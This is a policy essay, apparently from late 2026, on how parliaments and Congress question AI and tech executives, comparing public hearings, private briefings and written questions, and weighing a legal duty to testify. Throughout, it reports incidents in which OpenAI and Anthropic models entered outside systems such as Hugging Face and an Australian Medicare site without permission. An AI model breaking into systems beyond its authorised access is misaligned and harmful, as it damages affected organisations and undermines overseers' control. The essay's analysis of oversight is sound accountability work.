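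The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, by emailing a publicly listed address. Between those dates, it sent House Democrats the reply that Casar called insufficient. The public heard about the Medicare breach in late September from the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

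By then a joint committee of the Australian parliament was already looking into AI. It asked OpenAI to appear, and Altman declined. The company instead flew in its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Dinheiro Vivo wrote that the committee had called him, but press accounts of the hearing do not mention a binding summons, which would have had no force while he was in the United States. The committee questioned him in public, and parliament recorded the session on video.

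Kwon began with an apology and went on to concede several points:

- OpenAI should have told the government sooner, even with incomplete information;
- its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical counterparts, when they should have gone to ministers as well;
- the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it.

The last concession came in answer to a question, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and was probably the most useful thing the committee learned. It meant that Australia depended on OpenAI to find out that OpenAI's own model had broken in. Kwon said OpenAI was now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and that an alarm now went off if a model in training used the internet in a way it was not meant to. He credited the new monitoring with letting OpenAI warn the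 state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The committee could not independently confirm most of this at the hearing.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Microsoft and Google also sent executives. By the time of the hearing, the government had set up a task force on the breaches. It was examining whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and considering a duty to report AI security incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome.

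### Mark Zuckerberg's refusals

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Several parliaments tried to question Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), in 2018 and 2019, but he was based in California.

The British request came from a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that investigates government departments and related subjects. Facebook sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, complained that Schroepfer had not fully answered about 40 questions, and warned that the committee would formally summon Zuckerberg the next time he entered the country. Zuckerberg did not appear. In November 2018, parliamentarians from nine countries held a joint hearing in London. Facebook sent a policy executive, Richard Allan,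 and the committee left an empty chair for Zuckerberg.

The same committee was much more successful with Ted Kramer, an American who was in London that month. His software company was suing Facebook, and he had with him internal documents that Facebook had disclosed in the lawsuit. A parliamentary officer escorted him from his hotel to Parliament, where MPs warned him that he risked a fine or prison. He handed the documents over, and the committee published many of them in December.

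MPs probably could not have carried out the threat. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. When the political strategist Dominic Cummings refused to appear before the same committee, the House found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019, but he was working for the prime minister three months later.

A Canadian House of Commons committee summoned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, to a hearing in Ottawa in May 2019, but Facebook sent two policy officials instead. The committee then ordered its chair to serve a summons on Zuckerberg or Sandberg if either entered Canada. The order lapsed when Parliament dissolved that September. Canadian MPs can be quite forceful with people inside the country. In 2024 they made Kristian Firth, a government contractor who had avoided a committee's questions, stand in the House of Commons chamber and answer them.

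Zuckerberg met the European Parliament's political leaders in Brussels on 22 May 2018, three days before the EU's new data protection law took effect, although Parliament could not have compelled him to attend. Parliament had planned a private meeting but agreed to broadcast it after members protested. The leaders asked all their questions first, which took about an hour, and Zuckerberg then spent less than half an hour answering the ones he chose. Parliament's main sanction is to bar a company's lobbyists from its buildings, as it did to Amazon in 2024 after the company repeatedly declined to attend hearings about its warehouses.

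AI companies have since treated Britain and Canada much the same way. In February 2025 a British select committee wanted to question Musk about false posts on X during riots, but heard from X's head of government affairs instead. X became part of Musk's AI company a month later. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI to Ottawa because it had banned the account of a future mass shooter without telling the police. OpenAI sent staff within days, but to a private meeting with a minister rather than a parliamentary hearing.

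### Why companies came, and whom they sent

SpaceX is the clearest evidence that compulsion works, because it ignored a subpoena and gave in only when the council turned to a judge. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which accepted after a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly asking for regulation at the time and would have found it awkward to stay away even without the warning.

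When OpenAI appeared in Sydney, it was dealing with a government that was deciding whether to regulate it and whether it had broken the law. Zuckerberg appeared in Brussels when he was about to come under a law that the European Parliament had helped to write. Compulsion cannot explain either appearance. A legislature with influence over a company's business can evidently get senior people to travel, though it may have to accept their terms.

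Companies probably send policy and technical executives because legislators usually let them choose who testifies. For example, SpaceXAI could have sent any representative to comply with New York's subpoena. Policy officials know the bills and are used to hostile questions, and their bad answers make less news than Altman's would. They can also truthfully say that they do not know what the chief executive was told.

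A deputy is the better witness on some questions. Graham and Orr work on safety every day and probably know more than Amodei about how particular tests went. But neither could decide when Anthropic will release a model, and Dwyer was unlikely to know why OpenAI's tests continued after the warnings in May. A state or foreign legislature that wants Altman's own answer would have to name him in its order, refuse a substitute and serve him on its own territory. Every legislature except California's could serve him only if he traveled there.

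## Choosing between a public hearing, a private briefing and written questions

Once a witness has agreed or been compelled to answer questions, the committee has to choose a format. AI chief executives have answered members of Congress at public hearings, over private dinners and in letters their staff wrote. The format has greatly affected how people could use the answers.

| Format | Oath | Record | Time per questioner | Access to secrets | Checking answers later |
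|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Often; the chair decides | Video and a transcript, open to anyone | Usually five minutes a round | Poor, because everyone can listen | Easy, for outsiders too |
| Closed hearing | Often; the chair decides | A transcript, which may stay secret | Usually short rounds | Good, including classified material | Possible for members and cleared staff |
| Transcribed interview | Sometimes | Word for word; the committee decides whether to publish it | Hours | Fair; the witness's lawyers may object | Easy once the transcript is out |
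| Informal briefing | No | Usually only private notes | Up to the company | Good, but the company chooses what to share | Very hard |
| Written questions | Rarely | The questions and answers themselves | No limit, but no immediate follow-up | Fair, if the committee accepts confidential answers | Easy, if the answers are specific |

A closed hearing is a formal committee session without the public or the press. Members have to vote to close it, on grounds such as national security or trade secrets.

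A written record of the testimony matters more than an oath. Lying to a committee's inquiry can be a crime even when the witness is not under oath, but it is very hard to prosecute or even embarrass a witness without a record of what they said.

### Public testimony from 2023 to 2025

Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. The evening before, he had shown ChatGPT to about 60 House members at a private dinner. He told the senators under oath that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

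John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman which rules he would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's capacity to copy itself out of its developer's control. Kennedy asked whether he would like to run the agency, and Altman said he loved his current job.

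The hearing put a clear policy position on the record, but it was friendly and most of the answers were opinions. Two were specific enough for outsiders to check. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, and he told Kennedy he had no equity in OpenAI. In a late 2024 interview, he said he did have a tiny indirect interest through an old investment fund. Anyone could compare this with his answer to Kennedy because that answer was short, factual and on video.

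Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He warned that within two or three years AI systems might supply the knowledge that most people lack to carry out a large biological attack. He based this warning on a study with biosecurity experts, and said Anthropic had briefed government officials on it. The senators could hardly examine the evidence in public, because a detailed account might have helped an attacker.

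Amodei's forecast at least included a date. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would give this kind of help. This supports the forecast only partially at best, because Anthropic was judging its own product. Amodei also told the senators that powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders. On 30 November 2026 he went further and called for the government to have the power to halt AI development temporarily, The Business Times reported.

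On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to discuss how the United States could stay ahead of China. Altman said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", and asked for a single "light touch" federal framework.

By June 2026 Altman was making a similar case in private. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that he was urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a launch. He wanted them instead to fund more AI testing at the Commerce Department and to hire scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days of testing before release, and Altman's proposals would have kept that testing voluntary.

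In three years, Altman went from asking for an agency that could refuse a licence to asking Congress not to create such an agency. He supported testing throughout, but stopped asking for the government to have the power to act on a bad result. He may have had good reasons, such as stronger Chinese competitors or a fear that a licensing office would be slow, but the change also suited OpenAI commercially. His 2023 and 2025 positions are on the public record, while his 2026 position was reported by unnamed people familiar with his message. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". It is unclear whether this means licences again. A senator could read him his 2023 answer and ask what changed his mind.

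Chief executives have sometimes sent someone else to public hearings. In late 2025 a House committee invited Amodei to testify about Chinese hackers' use of Claude, but Anthropic sent Logan Graham. Graham also represented the company in New York.

### Private meetings

Between September and December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". These were large briefings, although some people called them hearings. Nobody took an oath, and at the first forum the senators in the audience could not question the speakers directly.

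The chief executives of more than a dozen AI companies attended that forum, according to a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. The senators learned almost nothing from this, because an executive who wanted licensing and one who wanted a few voluntary standards could both raise a hand. Schumer's office later published written statements from many participants, but no transcripts.

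Informal meetings also let executives choose their audience. Nvidia's Jensen Huang held a closed meeting with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025, while Nvidia was lobbying over chip exports. Democrats could not attend, and most of the Republicans would not discuss what he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

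In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a public hearing. He declined and offered to host lawmakers at Nvidia's headquarters instead, The Herald Business reported. He then had a private dinner with Republican senators. Warren complained about the dinner in the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026).

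The senators had reason to regret these arrangements. According to WSOC-TV, Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts told Huang at a hearing in December 2026 that Huang had personally assured members of the committee that chip smuggling was not an issue. If Huang gave that assurance in a private meeting, there is probably no record of his exact words.

Altman's meetings after the Hugging Face break-in were just as hard to follow. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, invited him and Huang in the last week of July, but Warner's spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). On 29 July Altman also met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno. He told reporters that he had discussed the hack "a little bit" with senators and that it was not the focus of the day's meetings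 (CNA, *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*).

Altman gave his most informative public answer of the visit to a reporter who asked whether OpenAI could have hacked other systems. "I mean there could be, yeah," he replied. When asked whether the company was looking into those systems, he said thank you and moved on, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. News of the Medicare breach later showed that his first answer was right. The senators may have got a fuller answer in private, but nobody outside the room can tell whether they did.

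### The argument over closed sessions

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, want the next Senate to do its AI work in public. They objected to the Insight Forums in 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while the public and the press could not assess the executives' claims. They also worry about who was missing, particularly people directly affected by badly designed AI systems. In their view, national security does not justify closed hearings, since even the commission on the September 11 attacks recognised the importance of public ones.

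They also partly blame the closed forums for the failure of several AI bills, arguing that without public hearings few people understood the proposals or saw a need to act. This is the weakest part of their case. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already held three public hearings on AI by September 2023, and the framework they proposed did not become law either. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The complaint about the missing record is much stronger, because a senator who wants to compare Altman's present views with what he said at the first forum has to ask someone who was there.

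People who favour closed sessions usually argue that witnesses are more candid in them. An executive can admit a problem without moving the share price or giving a quotation to someone who is suing the company. This argument became more relevant to Amodei when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

Some matters cannot be discussed in public. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to attend a classified session on 9 December, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The details behind Amodei's biological warning would need a similar session.

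Legislators also have less reason to perform when there are no cameras. At Huang's public hearing, Kennedy asked how he could have failed to suspect that a business contact was a spy. According to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Kennedy also asked whether Huang thought Elvis was still alive and whether one could land on the sun at night. The questions drew laughter but no information about chips. But members may still perform after a private briefing, by giving reporters their own versions of what happened.

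These are all reasons to keep some answers secret, at least for a while. A closed hearing or a transcribed interview can keep them secret and still leave a record, which the Insight Forums did not.

### Jensen Huang's week in Congress

In the first week of December 2026, Congress questioned Nvidia about restricted chips in China on three consecutive days, twice in private and once in public, which allows a rough comparison of the formats. Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore under investigation for smuggling the chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

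House chairmen first asked Huang for a briefing on 4 November. Eight days later they asked for transcribed interviews instead, in separate letters to Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026).

Huang's interview on 1 December lasted nearly 12 hours. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported that he was under oath. The chairmen and senior Democrats of two committees attended with a lawyer from each side. Ozimek's *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (2026) reported that eight lawyers advised Huang in the room, and that one chairman, John Moolenaar, complained that they often told Huang not to respond in the way members wanted.

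The hearing produced few facts about Megaspeed. By the House Foreign Affairs Committee's account, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to it, how much revenue the sales had brought in or why they stopped. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* compared these answers with his earlier public statements. On 29 October he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's use of its chips and "counted every one". Huang may have forgotten the number. Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US–China technology competition, told CBS that he thought Huang was being careful, not disingenuous. But if Nvidia counted the chips, the company has the number, and a committee can ask for it.

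The interview did produce leads. Huang said that he had regularly deleted his messages, including some with Trump, and promised to keep them from then on. He also said the White House had given him guidance on his testimony, and the committees obtained the memo. He told them that Teter was in charge of compliance.

The next day the same members put many of the same questions to Teter for nine or ten hours. The other chairman, Brian Mast, said Teter "knew all the answers in a very forthright way", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang's testimony in widening inquiry*. Mast also said Teter never invoked the Fifth Amendment or attorney–client privilege, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Huang grilled over security risks involving China and advanced chips*. Teter denied being in charge of compliance. He also said that he took loaner devices to China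 as standard practice, whereas Huang had taken his own phone and laptop.

Moolenaar was less impressed than Mast. He said that Teter made conflicting statements about who was ultimately responsible for policy and could not give straight answers about export controls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers say Nvidia counsel contradicted Huang after closed-door House interview* (2026). The separate interviews therefore showed that Nvidia's two most relevant officers disagreed about who ran compliance, but did not establish which of them was right.

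Outsiders cannot yet judge for themselves, because the committees had not released the transcripts they promised when Huang returned to Congress on 3 December.

Huang's public hearing before the Senate Banking Committee lasted more than three hours. The chairman, Tim Scott, gave each senator six minutes instead of the usual five, according to International Business Times' *Warren Accuses Jensen Huang of Lying to Investors*. Huang's opening statement was largely the one he had used on Tuesday, but at this hearing he made the clearest admission of the week: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." On Tuesday, according to one Democrat, he had accepted that American chips were reaching China but had not specifically said they were Nvidia's.

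He also confirmed that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive he had been in a relationship with, had asked him for a job at Nvidia, WHDH reported. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Teter had told the House about the request the day before, but Huang had not.

The order of the sessions probably affected these answers as much as the cameras did. By Thursday Huang knew which of his answers had gone badly, and both he and the senators had heard accounts of Teter's testimony.

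Six minutes was not long enough to pursue an evasive answer. Warren reminded Huang of a November 2025 interview in which he said Nvidia had found "no diversion", and asked whether chips were in fact being diverted when he said it. Huang replied that, based on its investigations at the time, Nvidia had not believed Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He had answered a narrower question about what Nvidia believed about one customer. Warren then asked whether he was the only chief executive in the world who didn't read front-page stories about his own business. Repeating her original question would have been more useful. When she asked whether his past statements about Megaspeed were true, he said only that he had "made statements that were truthful".

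The senators did get some dates from Huang, who said he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed in 2024 and that Teter put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. He could not recall when he found out about the list. Nvidia's internal messages might show when he did, if they still exist, and Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve everything relevant (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

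### How to get answers that others can check

Legislators can check an answer later if it contains a date, a number, a name or a document. A senator questioning Altman might ask when an OpenAI employee first reported that agents were using the unauthorised message board, whom that employee told, and whether the report was in writing. The senator should ask these questions one at a time, because a witness who faces several at once can answer only the easiest. If Altman says he does not know or does not recall, the senator can ask who would know, and the committee can call that person next.

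A witness who is asked a narrow question need not volunteer anything just outside it. A senator who asked only about Hugging Face would not have heard about Medicare. So a committee also needs to ask at least one question that calls for a complete list, like Hawley's request for every such incident since OpenAI was founded. It should ask that question in writing, since no chief executive could answer it reliably from memory.

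All of this is easier if the committee gets documents before it questions the witness. In January 2026 Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on China, reported, using records it had obtained, that Nvidia had given technical support to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose AI the Chinese military later used (*Moolenaar*, 2026). When Huang said in December that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, members could compare his answer with that report. A committee's own letters can also help. At the public hearing Senator Jim Banks waved a letter that he and Warren had sent Huang a year earlier, warning him of the risks, which made it harder for Huang to say that he had only recently understood them.

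Witnesses from the same company should answer the same core questions separately, and it is usually better to start with the subordinate. The House interviewed Huang before Teter. Huang's interview was over by the time Teter contradicted him, so the Senate, rather than the House, got to use the discrepancy. Separate sessions are not a complete safeguard, because company lawyers can prepare both witnesses and may sit in on both interviews.

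The last step, after a Senate hearing, is for members to send the witness written questions and publish the replies. When Kevin Warsh was nominated to chair the Federal Reserve, for example, Democrats sent him questions in lettered parts, with footnotes to the posts and press reports they quoted (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Each question is printed directly above the reply, so it is hard to answer a different one unnoticed. But Warsh had a reason to cooperate because he needed senators' votes, whereas OpenAI had no such reason to give the House Democrats full answers in August.

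A committee chair could make written questions more effective by sending them on the committee's authority and setting a date for the witness to return if the replies are incomplete. The chair could also ask the chief executive to sign the answers personally, which would make it harder for the executive to blame the staff who drafted them.

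## Should AI chief executives have a legal duty to testify regularly?

A committee can question Altman or Amodei only if its chair or a majority of its members want to. A law could change that by requiring chief executives to appear on fixed dates or within a set time after something goes wrong. As of 4 December 2026, no such law exists for AI companies, and there is no sign of a pending bill to create one.

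### What the pending bills require instead

The most developed AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It would make large developers publish risk plans, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers all nine sections of the bill and mentions no duty on executives to testify. The individuals who must sign certifications are the auditors. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a lead auditor certifies each yearly audit, and the largest developers also need an outside assessor to certify a report at least every six months.

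The bill would tell Congress little about individual incidents. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours, but the report would be confidential. From 2028, the under secretary would send Congress a yearly report with only "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said the OpenAI break-in was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But a committee reading the yearly report might learn that developers had lost control of four models and still need a witness to find out which developers they were.

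Other proposals also put their duties on companies or agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators in September discussed letting the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) summarises 23 bills on AI developers and users. None of the summaries mentions executive testimony, though the list is selective and predates the July incidents. The frontier AI laws of California and New York also put their reporting duties on companies.

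Politicians' language can blur the difference between a single appearance and a standing duty to testify. On 23 November Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and two cabinet secretaries "must also testify under oath", by which he meant one appearance. Hendrix and Jackson include his statement in their list of planned investigations.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January unless it passes first. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* (NDTV Profit) reports that Trahan plans a new bill next year on independent testing and liability. Finance has the best precedents for anyone who wants to add a duty to testify.

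### The Federal Reserve chair and the bank chief executives

Under 12 U.S.C. 225b, the chair of the Federal Reserve must appear before Congress around 20 February and 20 July each year, whichever party runs the committee. The statute sets monetary policy and the state of the economy as the subject and requires a written report with each hearing, which members can read beforehand. Because the law schedules these hearings, people don't generally treat the chair's appearance as an accusation.

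The Fed statute sets no penalty for a chair who fails to testify, and none has ever really been needed, because the president nominates the chair, the Senate confirms the appointment, and Congress can rewrite the Fed's powers. Altman holds a private job that Congress did not give him, so a law that copied the Fed's schedule would also have to give him a reason to comply.

Bank chief executives are a closer comparison. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, became chairman of the Senate Banking Committee in 2021 and began holding what he called annual oversight hearings with the heads of the largest banks. The hearings took place in May 2021, September 2022 and December 2023. At the first, Elizabeth Warren asked Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase to refund nearly $1.5 billion in overdraft fees the bank had collected during the pandemic. Dimon refused, which at least gave the committee a clear answer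 from someone with the authority to agree.

No statute required these hearings. Brown lost his seat in 2024, and Tim Scott, the Republican who took over the committee, did not continue them in 2025. Democratic chairs could start a similar series for AI companies in January without passing a law, but it would probably end when they no longer held the chairs.

### Personal certification

In February 2002 Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, told Congress that he was not an accountant and had not known about the accounting fraud that destroyed the company. That July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made this defence harder to use. The chief executive and finance chief of every listed company must now sign each quarterly and annual report and certify that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they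 are responsible for the internal controls that bring important information to them, and that they have recently checked whether those controls work. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can get up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful.

A Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki would apply the idea outside accounting. It would require chief executives to certify annual filings about their compliance with immigration hiring law, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a deficient report.

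An AI version could require the chief executive to sign two statements every quarter, one that an attached list includes every serious incident the executive knows of, and the other that the company has a working system for getting warnings to senior leaders. The second would have been awkward for Altman to sign in the summer of 2026, because what OpenAI staff saw in late May had not reached the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. Having to vouch for the reporting system would have given him a reason to test it. The executive should not have to certify that a model is "safe", because AI safety has no agreed standards comparable to accounting rules, so the signature would mean very little.

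The evidence on whether certification works is mixed. In 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that shares in 42 banking groups rose slightly when the executives signed. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no detectable effect in a broader set of companies. Both papers measured whether investors were reassured, which is only loosely related to whether executives became more honest.

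Prosecutors have also struggled to enforce the certification rule. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under it. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Executives can also protect themselves by having their subordinates sign first, so that they can say they relied on their staff.

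Amodei will have to sign Sarbanes-Oxley certifications now that Anthropic is a listed company. These cover financial reporting and other information that matters to investors, so they will cover a safety failure only if it is serious enough to affect the value of the shares.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is invented to show what a drafter would have to settle. It comes from no bill.

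> The chief executive of any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must testify before a committee of Congress within 60 days of a serious incident.

The revenue threshold resembles those in real proposals. Cybersecurity Dive reported the same figure in the draft Great American AI Act, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu has publicised a House bill for companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it sold anything, and the clause would not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act relies more on spending, with a threshold of $1 billion on AI development over three years, but its "large" tier also requires revenue above $50 million, so a company with no sales would still escape that tier's duties. A threshold based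 only on spending or computing power would be better.

The term "chief executive" also needs a definition. At Google, it could mean the head of the parent company, Alphabet, or the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The clause should define it as the person with the final say over training and releasing models, since the committee will want to ask about those decisions.

The clause does not say when the 60 days begin. Anthropic's earliest known intrusion took place in April, but the company did not find it until late July, so 60 days counted from the intrusion would have run out before Amodei knew about it. Counting from discovery avoids this problem, but it rewards companies that do not look for incidents. The FRONTIER Act counts its 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which is a sensible compromise.

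A 60-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery of the Hugging Face break-in, would have fallen on Friday, 18 September. According to WLRN, that was the last week the House had to act before its election break. Altman would have testified about three weeks after OpenAI published its fuller account, so members could have read it first. Under a 14-day deadline, he would have given answers based on the incomplete July version.

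If a serious incident triggers the duty to testify, someone has to decide which incidents are serious. A company would be tempted to call its own incidents minor. If the committee chair decides, the duty depends on the majority again. The under secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act might be more neutral, but the commerce secretary would appoint that person.

The bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophe, "loss of control", and certain kinds of deception by a model. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as loss of control, though OpenAI could dispute that because the bill does not define the phrase. Anthropic's intrusions would be harder to classify, since the company said its models had believed they were in a simulation.

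A narrower test would be whether a model entered an outside organisation's system without permission. The organisation could confirm this from its own records, and the test would have included the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's three intrusions and the Australian Medicare breach. It might also include many trivial events, so one hearing should be allowed to cover several.

A statutory duty to testify would be no easier to enforce than a subpoena unless the statute added a penalty. The U.S. House text would fine developers up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules, or up to $365 million a year, which a company with OpenAI's resources could pay. The federal attorney general, who answers to the president, might also decline to sue. The FRONTIER Act partly solves this for its own duties by letting state attorneys general bring cases, but it would be unusual for a state to enforce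 an appearance before Congress.

The law also could not easily force an unwilling committee to hold the hearing, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. A chair friendly to the company could schedule a ten-minute hearing on a Friday afternoon. So testimony would still depend partly on the majority's goodwill. The law could require the executive to publish a signed written account by day 60, whether or not the committee meets.

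### Criminal exposure and compelled speech

The clause would bring executives before Congress when they were most likely to be under investigation, and so most likely to invoke the Fifth Amendment.

The Supreme Court has allowed some compulsory reporting that might help prosecutors. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law requiring drivers to stop and give their names after an accident, partly because the law applied to all motorists, not just people suspected of crimes. Altman would have a stronger objection than a motorist, because a committee would ask him for much more than his name. A yearly duty would be easier to defend than one triggered by an incident, since it would not single out executives after something had gone wrong. Companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, so the law could require OpenAI to provide the basic facts in writing and leave the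 executive to answer questions about decisions.

The First Amendment is a smaller obstacle to factual questions. Courts have long treated giving evidence as a general duty, and in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959) the Supreme Court upheld a contempt conviction despite the witness's free-speech objection. Compelling opinions is legally riskier. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A law could probably require Amodei to state the date of an intrusion, but a requirement to estimate the probability of human extinction every year might not survive a challenge, and the estimate would be of little use. No court has ruled on a duty of this kind for AI executives.

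### Whether regular hearings would achieve anything

The strongest reason for the duty is that companies would have to send the person in charge rather than deputies like those who appeared in Sydney and New York. Regular hearings would also let members follow up on promises. On 30 November, for example, Amodei said Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory, according to The Business Times. At a hearing in 2027, members could ask how long the delay lasted and what improved.

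Some research suggests that hearings change behaviour. Brian Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, compared problems at federal agencies that had drawn an oversight hearing with similar problems that had not. Those that had drawn a hearing were nearly a fifth less likely to recur. However, agencies depend on Congress for their budgets and OpenAI does not, so the effect on a company could be much smaller.

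Hearings can also damage reputations. Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, matched more than 3,500 investigative hearings with five decades of opinion polls. They estimated that 20 extra days of hearings in a month lowered the president's approval by about 2.5 percentage points. In an accompanying experiment, accusations did more damage when people heard that a congressional committee had made them. This suggests that executives have reason to fear a bad hearing, although it does not show that the accusations were true.

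Members also use hearings to grandstand. *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (Ju Yeon Park, 2021) studied the transcripts of 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Crowd workers judged a sample of members' statements, and software trained on those judgements scored the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had less power over policy, for instance when they were in the minority and the other party also held the White House. A yearly AI hearing with no decision attached would therefore tend to produce grandstanding. Linking it to something Congress must decide, such as whether to renew a developer's reporting exemptions or fund the auditors, might help.

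Executives also perform at hearings, and a guaranteed appearance gives them a yearly chance to influence the rules. At Brown's hearing in December 2023, the bank chiefs spent much of their time attacking a proposal to make large banks hold more capital. The following September, a Federal Reserve official announced a plan to roughly halve the increase. The banks had also lobbied and advertised heavily, so the hearing may have contributed little. Still, an AI committee should have an independent auditor testify alongside the chief executive, so that members hear more than one account.

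Lawyers would make the answers duller, because even routine testimony like the Fed chair's carries some risk. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the chair, disclosed that federal prosecutors had subpoenaed the Fed over what he had said about a building renovation when he testified at a regular Senate hearing. An AI chief executive who had criticised the administration would remember that and say as little as possible.

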